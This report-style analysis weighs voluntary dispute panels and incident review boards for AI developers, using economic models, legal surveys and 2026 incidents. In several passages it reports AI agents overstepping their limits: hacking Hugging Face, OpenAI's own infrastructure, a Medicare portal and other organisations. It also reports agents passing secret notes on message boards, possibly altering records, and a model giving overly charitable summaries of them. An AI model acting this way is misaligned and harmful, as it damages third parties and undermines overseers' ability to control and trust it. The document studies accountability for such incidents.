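The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a shorter summary for Redwood, adds that the agreement also excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May and the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. The reviewers' report came out on the same day as OpenAI's, which they had not seen beforehand and were not asked to confirm. OpenAI's account is therefore the only one available on the questions that mattered most to Hugging Face.

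Some of the obstacles were practical. The reviewers could not run experiments on the internal model that had done most of the damage, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either. The reviewers also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request each set of data. They could not rule out that agents had deleted or altered some of the records before anyone copied them.

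The material was also far too much for three people to read, so they gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. It made errors that they did not catch for some time, and its summaries were sometimes too charitable to the agents. They did not notice it lying, but were not confident that they would have. A joint board would face the same volume of data, but it could use a model from a company with no stake in the case.

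OpenAI could also redact any information that was not already public. The private version of the report contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the reviewers paraphrased some of the others. The report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the marked redactions. This is a decent safeguard, because readers would have known if OpenAI and the reviewers had failed to agree on an important omission. But OpenAI, the company under review, still made the final decision on what to leave out.

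The reviewers knew that a damaging report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and they acknowledge that this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions. In the discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers are active, one commenter argued that no other industry would call the report independent, since OpenAI had editorial control and could refuse access next time. Another thought the review was limited but much better than having only the company's account.

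The complaint about editorial control seems overstated. OpenAI twice let the reviewers return after they pointed out gaps in the data, and the reviewers published findings unfavorable to OpenAI, including that about 700 of its agents joined the attack. The complaint about scope is much stronger, because the reviewers could not have told Hugging Face whether OpenAI had been careless, however honestly they answered their seven questions.

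### What Hugging Face asked for

Hugging Face had a say in the technical investigation but apparently none in the outside review. Hugging Face and OpenAI did forensic work together. OpenAI also contributed to Hugging Face's own post-mortem and admitted the company to a programme that gives trusted defenders access to OpenAI models' cybersecurity capabilities. Wijk and colleagues describe the review's terms and drafting as matters between themselves and OpenAI, and in their account Hugging Face did not help frame the questions or comment on the drafts.

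Hugging Face made its requests to OpenAI in a meeting and then on social media. By 24 July, other AI executives were also pressing OpenAI for details, and neither company had yet given the exact date of the attack, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The next day Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote that he had met OpenAI's executives. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that he asked OpenAI to release the details of the hack for others in the industry to study, and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence. Ticong (2026), in *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute*, specifies that the details he wanted were the agents' "traces", the step-by-step records of what they did. Delangue also publicly asked why frontier developers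 did not routinely analyse such logs, according to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026).

He got part of what he asked for in the first request. OpenAI published 37 pages and the reviewers 91, but the public received only extracts from the traces. OpenAI's updates to its statement in late July do not mention the computing power.

A dispute panel could have helped decide which traces Hugging Face needed to understand the damage, which contained trade secrets, and whether Hugging Face's engineers could read the sensitive ones in private. The request for $100 million suits a panel less well. Delangue asked for computing power to build defences, not compensation for a measured loss, so a panel would have had no obvious standard for deciding what was fair. It could still have helped the two companies negotiate.

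Hugging Face might not have filed a case even if a panel had existed. In OpenAI's statement of 21 July, Delangue thanked the company for its collaboration, and TechSpot's *Hugging Face CEO isn't suing OpenAI* reported about a week later that he was not going to court. He may have been satisfied with OpenAI's cooperation. He may also have been reluctant to fall out with a large company that was a customer and held most of the evidence. A panel would do little for a company worried about such a falling-out unless filing a case were routine enough not to look hostile.

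### What public authorities asked for

The incident fell only partly under public authorities' jurisdiction. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents applies only once a company has placed a model on the market, and OpenAI never released the internal model that drove the attack. It did sell GPT-5.6 Sol, which Greenblatt estimates was responsible for roughly 5% of the activity. Lawyers could dispute whether that model's involvement triggers the duty, especially as OpenAI was running it without its usual safeguards. A voluntary board could avoid this dispute by agreeing in advance to review incidents involving unreleased models.

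Delangue wanted a law requiring companies to publish their agents' traces, including what the engineers had asked for. Under the voluntary federal practices, a developer would share such records only with the organisations its agents compromised. That would give Hugging Face the evidence it needed, but it would not let other companies study the attack.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI cites the incident, and a court may eventually decide whether OpenAI should have acted on the earlier warnings. But that case is about the state's complaints and will follow the court's timetable. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, used to write public accounts of major hacks without deciding liability.

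### The Medicare portal

OpenAI took far longer to tell the Australian government about an intrusion than it took to tell Hugging Face. On 18 June, one of its agents got into a public portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, 84 days later. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the incident public on 24 September after a phone call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). The portal held aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies, and the government found that the agent had not reached anyone's personal information. Albanese still complained that OpenAI had taken too long to report the intrusion, and his government now plans to legislate.

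A joint board could have established when OpenAI's records first showed the intrusion and when its staff recognised it. Without those dates, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the 84 days was due to slow detection and how much to slow disclosure. OpenAI was already reviewing its agents' wider activity by 28 July, six weeks before it told Australia. A board would therefore want to know when that review first covered the June logs.

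A joint review board could not have decided whether OpenAI had broken Australian law or what penalty it deserved. A government also has its own investigators and little reason to take its complaint to a body run by companies. A panel limited to disputes between developers could not have heard the case, because only one developer was involved.

### The tests run by Irregular

Over seven weeks, three developers separately disclosed incidents connected with Irregular, a security start-up that tests AI models for their developers. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that its models had hacked three organisations during such tests. It had discovered this by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. On 5 August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet and hacked another company, and blamed a misconfiguration. A spokesperson for Irregular linked Meta's incident to the test-environment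 problem that Anthropic had disclosed.

Google confirmed only on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal asked, that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May. This was 50 days after Anthropic's announcement and 110 to 140 days after the hacks. The Associated Press does not report when Google first knew about them.

A joint incident review board would have helped most in this case. Each developer could examine its own test runs, but the cause apparently lay in an environment that several of them used. A board with access to Irregular's configuration records and all three companies' logs could have established whether one fault caused every breach, who should have caught it, and which other customers needed to check their results. It could also have asked whether Google had looked for similar breaches after Anthropic's announcement, and what it had found. The three companies could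 already warn one another through the FMF, but the FMF had no public procedure for joint investigations.

A board of developers would have needed Irregular's consent too, and Irregular might reasonably fear that the companies would blame their contractor. The board could not have decided what Irregular owed its customers under their contracts, or what anyone owed the hacked organisations, which had not agreed to its procedures and might prefer to sue.

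### The attempts on a Canadian government site

Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, reported on 28 September that AI agents had tried to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June. The attempts were rudimentary and apparently failed, and the Canadian government found no sign that anyone had compromised its systems. Transluce thought the activity was consistent with other behaviour it had recently attributed to OpenAI's agents, but it could not confidently say that they were responsible. OpenAI replied that it was reviewing the findings and was in contact with the Canadian officials conducting the government's review.

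The Canadian government learned of the attempts from Transluce 123 days after the first and 111 days after the second. Developers hold records that could have shown much sooner who made them. A joint board could have asked every member to search its logs for contact with the site on those two dates and report the results confidentially. A match would probably have settled the question, and negative results from every member would have cleared OpenAI of a suspicion it would otherwise have to answer alone.

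The search would have worked only if members had kept adequate logs and reported honestly, and the board would have needed a way to check both. Even then, the search could not have identified an operator outside the board's membership, such as a developer that had not joined or someone running an open-weight model on a private computer.

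## Why would a company follow a ruling that nobody can enforce?

Economists have two explanations for why a company might comply with a finding it is free to ignore. It may lose its place in a profitable group if it refuses, or a mediator may find a settlement that both sides prefer to a fight. Both explanations come from mathematical models, and the only other evidence here is two laboratory experiments and a disputed piece of medieval history. None of the evidence comes from a real dispute panel for AI developers.

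### A judge without force

*The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) models the Champagne fairs, where merchants from across Europe traded in the 12th and 13th centuries. A merchant could promise good cloth, deliver bad cloth and go home before the buyer noticed. The fairs had judges, but in the paper's account the judges had little power over a merchant who had left.

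In the model, two honest traders earn 1 each, and two cheats earn nothing. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns more than 1, and the partner makes a loss. The model assumes that no two traders ever meet twice and that nobody sees anyone else's deals, so everybody cheats. If every trader knew how all the others had behaved, they would not need a judge, because they could all refuse to deal with a known cheat.

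A judge who keeps records can restore honest trade, even though he can't force anyone to pay. Each deal has five steps:

1. Each trader can pay a fee to ask the judge whether the other has any unpaid judgments.
2. They trade, honestly or not.
3. A trader whose partner cheated can sue, at a cost, but only if he paid for the inquiry in step 1.
4. The judge awards damages, which the cheat can pay or refuse to pay.
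5. The judge permanently records any refusal.

Traders deal honestly only with partners who have no unpaid judgments. A trader who cheats and then refuses to pay damages therefore earns nothing from trade again. Paying lets him trade as before, so he will pay as long as the damages are no more than his future trade is worth.

This limits what the judge can award. The damages must be high enough to cancel the gain from cheating and make it worthwhile for victims to sue, but not so high that the cheat abandons the fair instead of paying. The most a cheat will pay is (1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ), where Q is the fee and δ is the discount factor (the value today of 1 earned next period).

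Milgrom and colleagues give sample values to show that the system can work under difficult conditions. In the most extreme case, cheating pays seven times as much as honest trade, the inquiry fee takes a third of the honest profit, suing costs three times that profit, and half of any payment is lost in the transfer. Damages must cost the cheat six times the honest profit to deter him. At a discount factor of 0.9, his future trade is worth two-thirds of nine times that profit, which is also six. This is just enough to make him pay, and he would refuse if he were any less patient.

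In the model, when the system works, nobody cheats, so nobody sues. Traders still consult the judge before every deal, and the inquiry fee is the only running cost. An effective panel may therefore have no filings at all. But if a panel is deterring misconduct, there should be other evidence of use, such as members checking one another's records, which would be absent if the panel had been forgotten.

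Step 3 is also useful to AI developers. Checking a partner's record helps the whole community because it makes cheating unprofitable, but each trader would rather let others pay for it. The judge therefore hears complaints only from traders who have paid for the inquiry. A joint body could similarly hear complaints only from companies that share their own incident data.

The basic model assumes an honest judge. Milgrom and colleagues also consider a judge who threatens to invent an unpaid judgment against a trader unless the trader bribes him. Traders who expect one bribe to lead to further demands can resist by refusing to pay and taking their business away. Milgrom and colleagues found it harder to stop a trader with a real unpaid judgment from bribing the judge to hide it. A panel that relied on a few developers for its funding would have a similar problem if the largest of them defied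 a finding.

The history behind the model is doubtful. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011) found that public authorities enforced contracts at the fairs, in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?* The counts of Champagne ran four levels of courts, most of which could hear cases involving foreign merchants. By the 1260s, the officials in charge of the fairs could confiscate goods, impose fines and jail people.

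The counts did use exclusion as a threat. In 1242–3, after men from Piacenza kidnapped and robbed Italian merchants travelling to the fairs, the count threatened to ban all Piacenzan merchants unless the victims received compensation. But he was a ruler with his own courts and officials, not the private judge with a list of names that the model assumes. This does not refute the model's logic, but it removes its best-known example, because Champagne is better evidence for exclusion backed by public enforcement than for exclusion alone.

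### Why a mediator can do as well as an arbitrator

The law merchant model explains why a company might accept a finding that goes against it. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) examines whether a neutral third party can settle a dispute without any sanction. The paper is about wars between states, though economists use similar reasoning to explain costly lawsuits and strikes. In its model, two sides dispute a prize, and each knows whether it is strong or weak but not whether its opponent is. If they fight, they destroy part of the prize.

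They compare a binding arbitrator with a mediator who can only make recommendations. Surprisingly, the two prevent exactly the same share of fights.

To illustrate their formulas, suppose that the prize is worth 100, a fight destroys 20 of it, and each side has a two-thirds chance of being strong. A strong side would win the remaining 80 against a weak one, while two equally matched sides would expect 40 each.

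When a strong side faces a weak one, the best arbitrator awards the strong side 75 out of 100. The strong side would rather fight for 80, but it has given up the right to refuse the award. A mediator can't impose 75, so she offers the strong side 80 five times out of six and an even split the rest of the time, which still gives it 75 on average.

A strong side accepts the even split because it doesn't know whether its opponent is strong or weak. The mediator also recommends even splits to some pairs of strong sides, so a strong side offered one has a one-quarter chance of facing a weak opponent and a three-quarters chance of facing a strong one. A fight would get it 50 on average (a quarter of 80 plus three-quarters of 40), which is no better than the offer.

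The arbitrator and the mediator each settle two-thirds of disputes. If the two sides tell each other their strength directly and honestly, they settle at most 60%. The mediator does better because she can learn each side's strength without revealing it to the other.

She also has to leave some disputes unsettled. In this example, when both sides claim to be strong, she walks away three times out of four, and they fight. If she always found a compromise, a weak side would have no reason to admit that it was weak.

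The result depends on several assumptions:

- There are only two parties, and each has private information about how well it would do in a fight.
- A fight is costly.
- The mediator is neutral and keeps what she hears confidential.
- She can commit to walking away, even when a settlement still looks possible.

Hörner and colleagues find that mediation may work no better than direct talks if the mediator can't commit to walking away. They also note that earlier researchers found no advantage to mediation when the private information was about how much a fight would harm each side, rather than who would win.

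This model would have fitted a compensation dispute between OpenAI and Hugging Face fairly well, because each company would have known things about its own evidence that the other did not, and a lawsuit would have been expensive for both. It is a poor fit for a dispute over whether a rival's AI model is safe to release. The rival can release its AI model if mediation fails, so the mediator has little to offer it in return for a delay.

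The theory also did poorly in an experiment. In *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020) had pairs of participants negotiate over a shared resource, either directly or through a computer that followed the optimal mediation rules, which the participants knew. Participants were more honest with the mediator than with each other, and in particular more willing to admit weakness, but they did not reach peaceful settlements more often.

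One reason is that even a little lying by weak players can undermine the mediator's method. A strong player accepts an even split only if it trusts that its opponent is likely enough to be strong too. Lying weakens that trust, so some strong players reject the offer. Participants were not behaving randomly, and two-thirds of the weaker ones lost no more than 5% through their mistakes, but small individual mistakes still caused a lot of conflict. A panel for AI developers could reasonably hope for more candid accounts from confidential meetings, but it shouldn't count on more settlements.

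A panel could combine the mediator's secrecy with the medieval judge's disclosure of who has defied him, although the two theories seem to recommend opposite things. It could keep each company's evidence confidential and publish only whether the company had complied with the finding. The judge in the law merchant model reveals little more than that.

### What exclusion is worth and how delay reduces it

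A simplified example, constructed for this report, shows how much a voluntary body could ask of a member. Suppose membership is worth v per period after its costs, and a company values money in the next period at a fraction d of money now. If the company defies a finding, the other members exclude it from the next period onwards. It then loses dv + d²v + d³v + …, which equals dv/(1 − d). Complying at a cost of c is worthwhile if c is no more than this sum.

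If membership is worth $2 million a quarter, a company with a d of 0.9 will accept a finding that costs it up to $18 million, while one with a d of 0.8 will accept up to $8 million. The formula has the same form as the ceiling on damages in the law merchant model, with v replacing the profit from honest trade minus the inquiry fee.

Now suppose exclusion comes k quarters late because the body needs time to discover the breach, hear the case and act. On the day of the breach, the company values its loss from exclusion at only d^(k+1)v/(1 − d).

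| Delay before exclusion | Deterrent at d = 0.9 | Deterrent at d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $18.0 million | $8.0 million |
| 3 quarters | $13.1 million | $4.1 million |
| 6 quarters | $9.6 million | $2.1 million |
| 12 quarters | $5.1 million | $0.5 million |

Suppose a company with a d of 0.9 could gain $12 million by skipping a round of safety tests it had promised to run. A body that ruled promptly would deter the company, which would lose $18 million. A body that took six quarters to rule would not, because the company would value that later loss at only $9.6 million when it decided whether to skip the tests.

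The company might still comply when the finding arrived, because it would again be willing to pay up to $18 million to stay in. But $18 million due in six quarters is also worth only $9.6 million on the day of the breach, so the company would skip the tests and plan to pay later.

A voluntary body cannot make up for delay with a larger penalty. A court that took six quarters could restore its deterrent by raising the fine by about 88% or by charging interest. If a voluntary body already asking for $18 million raised its demand, the company would leave. Delay therefore weakens the body's sanction even if its members are completely willing to use it.

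Delay also discourages complaints, because a victim bears the cost of bringing a case now and benefits only later. In safety disputes, that benefit may also be small. The merchant in the model receives damages, but a developer that wins a recommendation for better monitoring at a rival gets only a slightly safer industry, which benefits everyone else too. A panel may need to award costs to successful complainants. An incident review board could avoid the problem by opening cases itself.

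The example probably understates the harm from delay, because it assumes that the gain from a breach stays the same however long the breach goes unnoticed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can race ahead or keep pace with progress in safety. If either gets too far ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. No outside authority enforces restraint. In one version, each firm sees its rival's progress only after a fixed delay, when the rival deploys what it has built.

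A firm that races secretly during the lag before its rival finds out keeps its lead afterward. For example, if a firm that develops safely advances at half the speed of one that races, six months of undetected racing produces a lead worth three months of all-out development. Whether restraint can last depends on the risk of disaster. When the risk is low, both firms race however quickly they can observe each other. When it is intermediate, they can sustain restraint only if the lag is short enough. When it is high, they can sustain restraint with any lag, although both may still race.

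A developer that believes a ruling's finding about its own system may also act on it because a disaster would ruin the developer too, even if nobody would exclude it for refusing. This reason is strongest when the risk is severe and the evidence is good, and would be much weaker for a complaint about late notification.

### How well the assumptions fit AI developers

A record-keeper matters less when there are only a few frontier developers. Medieval merchants needed a judge to keep records because they kept meeting strangers. The leading AI companies already know one another and would hear within hours if one of them rejected a published finding. They are more likely to have trouble excluding that company than finding out what it did.

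A merchant in the model loses nothing by refusing to deal honestly with someone who has an unpaid judgment, because that person would cheat him anyway. But if the FMF expelled one of its six members, the other five would lose that company's contributions. They might prefer to overlook the offence, and a member that expected them to would have little reason to comply.

An excluded developer might also be able to turn to another body. Milgrom and colleagues argue that reputation systems work better when they cover more traders, partly because a trader could otherwise cheat at a small fair and return to the medieval Champagne fairs in good standing. AI developers have several overlapping bodies, and expulsion from one wouldn't affect membership of another unless the bodies agreed to recognise each other's findings.

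The value of membership is the biggest unknown. Exclusion threatened a merchant's livelihood, but a developer expelled from the FMF could still sell its products. It would lose access to warnings about jailbreaks and attacks, some of which it might discover itself or read about later. Outsiders can't estimate what this access is worth, and the largest companies may value it least because they can do the most research on their own.

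The formula also gives the value membership would need to have for a developer to comply. If a panel recommended delaying a release, and the delay would cost the developer $100 million, membership would have to be worth about $11 million a quarter at a d of 0.9, or $25 million at a d of 0.8. Information sharing alone seems unlikely to be worth that much. A backstop could make up the difference if customers, insurers or governments treated members in good standing better, as happens with some voluntary bodies in other industries.

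Misconduct is also harder to detect than in the law merchant model, where a victim always knows that his partner cheated and the judge never makes a mistake. If a body discovered only half of all breaches, the deterrent in the example would fall from $18 million to $9 million, a slightly larger drop than a six-quarter delay would cause. Compliance is harder to check too, because a judge can easily tell whether a merchant has paid, but the parties could disagree about whether a company has followed an instruction to "improve your monitoring". Findings would be easier to enforce if the body specified actions and deadlines, such as giving a named company certain logs within two weeks.

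Discovering and disclosing an incident may cause more delay than the hearing, judging by the incidents of 2026. The outside review of the Hugging Face attack took weeks, but the intrusions by OpenAI's agent in Australia and by Google's model took months to become public. A panel with strict deadlines would shorten only the delay after somebody files a case. Fudenberg and Koh suggest reducing the earlier delay with embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company and track its internal progress. These evaluators could help a joint body learn of breaches sooner if they were free to report to it.

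The race between developers makes a company less likely to follow a ruling. A company that thinks the next year will decide its position has a low d, because it cares less about the benefits of membership three years from now. The race also raises c, since a month's delay does more harm when a rival is close behind. Fudenberg and Koh likewise find that impatience makes restraint harder to sustain.

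Some experimental evidence suggests that competitors respond to each other in this way. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 participants who played a simple race in pairs. In each round a player could choose safe development and advance one step, or unsafe development and advance one and a half steps at a growing risk of a setback. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Players who had fallen behind also chose it more often, though this result was less robust.

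These findings should be treated cautiously because the researchers looked for them after the data did not support their preregistered hypotheses, and because the participants were not running AI companies. But if developers behave similarly, a company that has fallen behind will be the least willing to accept a ruling that sets it back. It may be more willing if its rivals have to take the same precaution at the same time, because it would then lose less ground by complying.

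On these assumptions, a voluntary body could probably get developers to take steps that put little burden on them, such as preserving logs, warning an affected company or correcting a public account. It would struggle to get a developer to delay the release of an important model unless the developer believed the danger was real or a backstop imposed serious consequences for refusing.

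## What do companies say puts them off non-binding procedures?

When large companies don't use mediation, the reason their lawyers give most often is that the other side refused. The second most common reason, given much less often, is that the result isn't binding. There is less survey evidence about delay, partly because the most detailed survey didn't include it as a possible answer. The evidence comes from lawyers who handle commercial disputes, mostly about money. No survey covered AI developers' views on joint safety reviews, so applying the results to them is an inference.

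### Why large US companies avoided mediation

For *The Appropriate Resolution of Corporate Disputes* (1998), Lipsky and Seeber surveyed the chief lawyers of the 1,000 largest US companies in early 1997 and received 606 replies. They asked for a yes or no to each of 11 possible reasons for not using mediation, and asked a similar question about binding arbitration.

| Reason for not using the procedure | Mediation | Arbitration |
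|---|---|---|
| Other side unwilling | 75.7% | 62.8% |
| Non-binding | 40.9% | Not listed |
| Leads to compromise outcomes | 39.8% | 49.7% |
| Lack of confidence in the neutrals | 29.0% | 48.3% |
| No desire from senior management | 28.6% | 35.0% |
| Risk of exposing strategy | 28.6% | Not listed |
| Not confined to legal rules | 28.1% | 48.6% |
| Lack of company experience | 24.7% | 25.9% |
| Lack of qualified neutrals | 20.2% | 28.4% |
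| Too complicated | 4.6% | 9.9% |
| Too costly | 3.9% | 14.8% |
| Difficult to appeal | Not listed | 54.3% |

The top answer was that the other side refused, but the survey didn't record why. The other side may also have feared delay or disliked a non-binding result. Interviews suggested that proposing mediation can look like weakness, and that an opponent who expects a big win in court has little reason to compromise.

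Some resistance came from companies' own managers. One pharmaceutical firm estimated that mediation and arbitration would save it millions of dollars, but didn't adopt a policy of using them because its middle managers thought this would undercut their authority. An executive who had approved an AI model's release might feel the same about a panel that reviewed the decision.

The complaint about non-binding results may be partly about delay. A lawyer in Indiana called non-binding mediation "just an added step" that took time and money before the case went to litigation. Another said that when mediation failed, the company was in effect going to trial twice. Both objected to spending time on a procedure that might not end the dispute, so complaints about delay and about non-binding results are hard to separate in the survey's figures.

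In the same 1997 survey, 80% of the companies that had used mediation gave saving time as a reason, and 89% gave saving money. They were comparing it with going to court, and the time saved depends heavily on that comparison. Suppose a lawsuit takes 24 months and mediation takes two. If mediation settles half of all cases, trying it first cuts the average to 14 months, and it saves time overall as long as it settles more than one case in 12.

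A developer whose rival complains about its safety testing may not face a lawsuit. If it doesn't, it can ignore the complaint and carry on, and even a two-month procedure is a delay compared with that. Surveys of companies that expected to end up in court therefore probably understate how much the delay would bother AI developers.

### Binding procedures attract complaints too

More companies objected to arbitration because its decisions were hard to appeal (54%) than objected to mediation because it was non-binding (41%). A joint body that made its findings binding might therefore lose as many members as it gained. Many of the companies surveyed were happy to have a neutral person help them settle but didn't want to let that person decide the dispute.

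Stipanowich and Lamare (2014) found much the same in a 2011 follow-up survey of 368 large US companies. They reported why companies avoided arbitration but not why they avoided mediation, so there is no later figure to compare with the 41%. In corporate and commercial disputes, 52% of companies cited the difficulty of appeal. This survey did offer "too time consuming" as an answer, but only 11% chose it, placing it near the bottom of the list. The share citing cost rose from 15% to 23%.

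Lawyers in international disputes seem more worried about delay. Baker McKenzie's *The Future of International Arbitration* (2026) reports that 600 senior legal and risk professionals in six large economies ranked rising costs and delays as their second-highest concern about arbitration, after technology and data security. This is consistent with the 11%, since a company can complain that arbitration is slow and still use it.

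Mediation scores better than the binding procedures on both speed and cost in *International Dispute Resolution Survey* (Alexander, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). In 2025, the Singapore International Dispute Resolution Academy (SIDRA) asked 276 lawyers and executives from 25 countries to rate procedures they had used in 2023 and 2024.

| Share satisfied with | Mediation | Arbitration | Litigation |
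|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 85% | 54% | 68% |
| Cost | 77% | 41% | 65% |
| Direct enforceability | 79% | 73% | 81% |

The people who gave these ratings had chosen the procedures they rated, and they probably sent their harder cases to arbitration or court. Still, the ratings give little reason to think that non-binding procedures are especially slow.

Some of the delay also comes from behaviour that a joint body could control. White & Case's *2025 International Arbitration Survey* (2025), run with Queen Mary University of London, collected 2,402 responses and 117 interviews. When asked what most harmed efficiency in arbitration, 24% of respondents chose adversarial lawyers, 23% arbitrators who didn't manage the case actively, and 22% lawyers who did too much work on it. Half named expedited procedures as one of the most effective remedies. A joint body could limit the length of submissions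 and appoint a chair willing to enforce deadlines.

### What companies do

Most companies have used mediation, but many say its non-binding nature sometimes puts them off. In 1997, 87% had used it at least once in the previous three years, and by 2011, 98% had. In the 1997 group, 47% of companies that used mediation rarely gave its non-binding nature as a reason for sometimes avoiding it, compared with between 25% and 30% of those that used it frequently or very frequently. Experience with mediation may have eased the concern, or the companies that were most concerned may have used it less.

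Non-binding arbitration, the closest of these procedures to a dispute panel, differs from the others. Stipanowich and Lamare asked how often companies used each procedure in corporate and commercial disputes when no court had ordered it.

| Procedure | Always or frequently | Occasionally | Rarely or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary mediation | 47.6% | 37.5% | 14.9% |
| Binding arbitration | 14.7% | 37.2% | 48.0% |
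| Non-binding arbitration | 4.7% | 18.7% | 76.6% |

Companies use mediation ten times as often as non-binding arbitration, which is discouraging for anyone designing a dispute panel. They can reject the outcome of either procedure, so that freedom can't explain the difference. A likely reason is that mediation helps the two sides find terms they can both accept, while in non-binding arbitration they pay for a hearing and may end up with an opinion that the loser ignores. But the survey didn't ask for reasons, and companies may be unfamiliar with non-binding arbitration or have few contracts that provide for it.

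A panel could try to broker a settlement first, as a mediator would, and issue a finding only if that failed. It would have to be careful with what it heard in confidence, because a company won't admit a weakness to someone who may later rule against it.

Fact finding, the procedure closest to an incident review board, has become more common. In 1997, 20% of companies had used it in the previous three years, and in 2011, 31% had. It may appeal to companies that agree they have a problem but disagree about its cause. The survey didn't measure how often companies used it, so the results can't show whether they prefer it to non-binding arbitration.

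The World Bank's investment dispute centre, ICSID, handles disputes between foreign investors and governments. It offers both conciliation, which ends in non-binding recommendations, and binding arbitration, but nearly all of its cases are arbitrations. Alexander and colleagues found that most respondents chose arbitration for these disputes, and that their main considerations were direct enforceability and political sensitivity.

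Dislike of non-binding results is only part of the explanation for this. Many investment treaties give a government's consent to arbitration in advance, so an investor can start a case without first getting the government to agree. Conciliation might be more popular if treaties gave advance consent to it too. Respondents also said that being able to use mediation would improve how these disputes are handled.

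### What the Singapore Convention changed

People who handle international disputes value enforceability highly. In the survey by White & Case and Queen Mary, 87% preferred arbitration, either alone or combined with mediation or other procedures outside court and arbitration. Interviewees valued the worldwide enforceability of awards above arbitration's other advantages. The share preferring the combination rose from 34% in 2015 to 59% in 2021, then fell to 48% in 2025.

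Some interviewees called ADR a "waste of time". Others worried that an opponent might use a dispute board or an expert's opinion against the strengths of their case. Most accepted that ADR could reduce costs, especially between companies with a continuing contract and in industries such as construction, where dispute boards are common. AI developers that share suppliers or buy each other's services have such continuing relationships, but many of the organisations their agents might harm have none with the developers.

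One weakness of mediation is that settlements can be hard to enforce abroad. The Singapore Convention on Mediation, a United Nations treaty in force since 2020, makes this easier. Suppose a French company and a Singaporean company settle a dispute through mediation, and the French company then refuses to pay. Without the treaty, the Singaporean company would normally have to sue for breach of the settlement and then try to enforce the judgment abroad. In a country that has joined the treaty, it can ask a court to enforce the settlement directly.

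The treaty doesn't oblige anyone to mediate or settle, and it gives no force to a recommendation that a party has rejected. It also covers only international commercial settlements, so one between two Californian AI developers would normally fall outside it. It has 60 signatories but only 23 parties so far, according to Alexander and colleagues. The New York Convention, the equivalent treaty for arbitration awards, has 172 parties.

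SIDRA's researchers think the treaty is already changing attitudes. The share of mediation users who rated direct enforceability as important rose from 67% in their 2024 report to 87% in 2026. This is weak evidence that the treaty had an effect, because only 29% of the 2026 respondents, or about 80 people, had used mediation, and different people may have answered each time. Users may also have come to care more about enforcement for reasons unrelated to the treaty.

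Alexander and colleagues found that slightly more users were satisfied with enforceability in mediation (79%) than in arbitration (73%), even though arbitration is backed by a much stronger treaty. They suggest that losing parties increasingly challenge awards, while parties to a settlement tend to comply because they agreed to it. Consistent with this, the survey by White & Case and Queen Mary found that voluntary compliance was best for "consent awards", in which arbitrators record terms that the parties have agreed themselves. Only 8% of respondents said that parties rarely or never complied with these.

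This is another reason for AI developers to have a panel seek agreement on specific steps. The two companies could write those steps into a contract, which a court could enforce without any special treaty. This approach is less likely to work for a finding that one company never accepted.

### How far the answers apply to AI developers

The people who answered these surveys would not be the ones deciding whether a developer uses a joint body. In SIDRA's survey, 86% of respondents were outside lawyers and 5% were corporate executives. The two US surveys went to companies' own lawyers, who were closer to the decision. But a dispute over a dangerous model would also involve safety researchers, security staff and the chief executive, who may care less about legal rules than lawyers do and more about the release date.

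Stipanowich and Lamare acknowledge that companies with strong mediation and arbitration programmes may have been more willing to reply to the surveys, so the results may overstate how much large companies use these procedures. They saw no sign that this bias was worse in 2011 than in 1997.

Safety disputes also differ from disputes over money, where a mediator can split the sum and a company that waits for payment can receive interest. A decision on whether a model is safe to release is harder to split. Lipsky and Seeber found that companies were less willing to use mediation or arbitration when they thought an important principle was involved, and preferred judges when the stakes were very high. One manufacturer avoided mediation and arbitration because it wanted a reputation for never compromising in critical disputes. These findings are another reason to expect AI developers to resist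 a panel most when a major release is at stake.

Of the disputes covered by the surveys, technology disputes are the closest to AI safety and incident disputes, since they include disputes over data and system breaches. SIDRA's *International Dispute Resolution Survey* (2024) found that respondents most often used mediation for technology disputes but would have preferred litigation, and cared most about cost and speed. In the 2026 edition, arbitration was the most used procedure, and every respondent rated cost, speed and confidentiality as important. The large change in two years and the unanimous ratings suggest that few people answered these questions.

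In public, AI companies have emphasised other problems. Anthropic has pointed to the work of organising joint tests, and the Frontier Model Forum to the legal and competitive risks of sharing information. Both were discussing cooperation rather than disputes, so they had little reason to mention slow hearings or findings that a rival might ignore. A developer facing a complaint might worry about all of these problems.

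## What happened to voluntary bodies that were slow or could not punish?

The US Cyber Safety Review Board could not punish a company or force it to give evidence, yet Microsoft promised to carry out every recommendation the board made after a major hack. The board was also slow. It never did the first review the president ordered, and a new administration dismissed its members before they could finish their fourth review.

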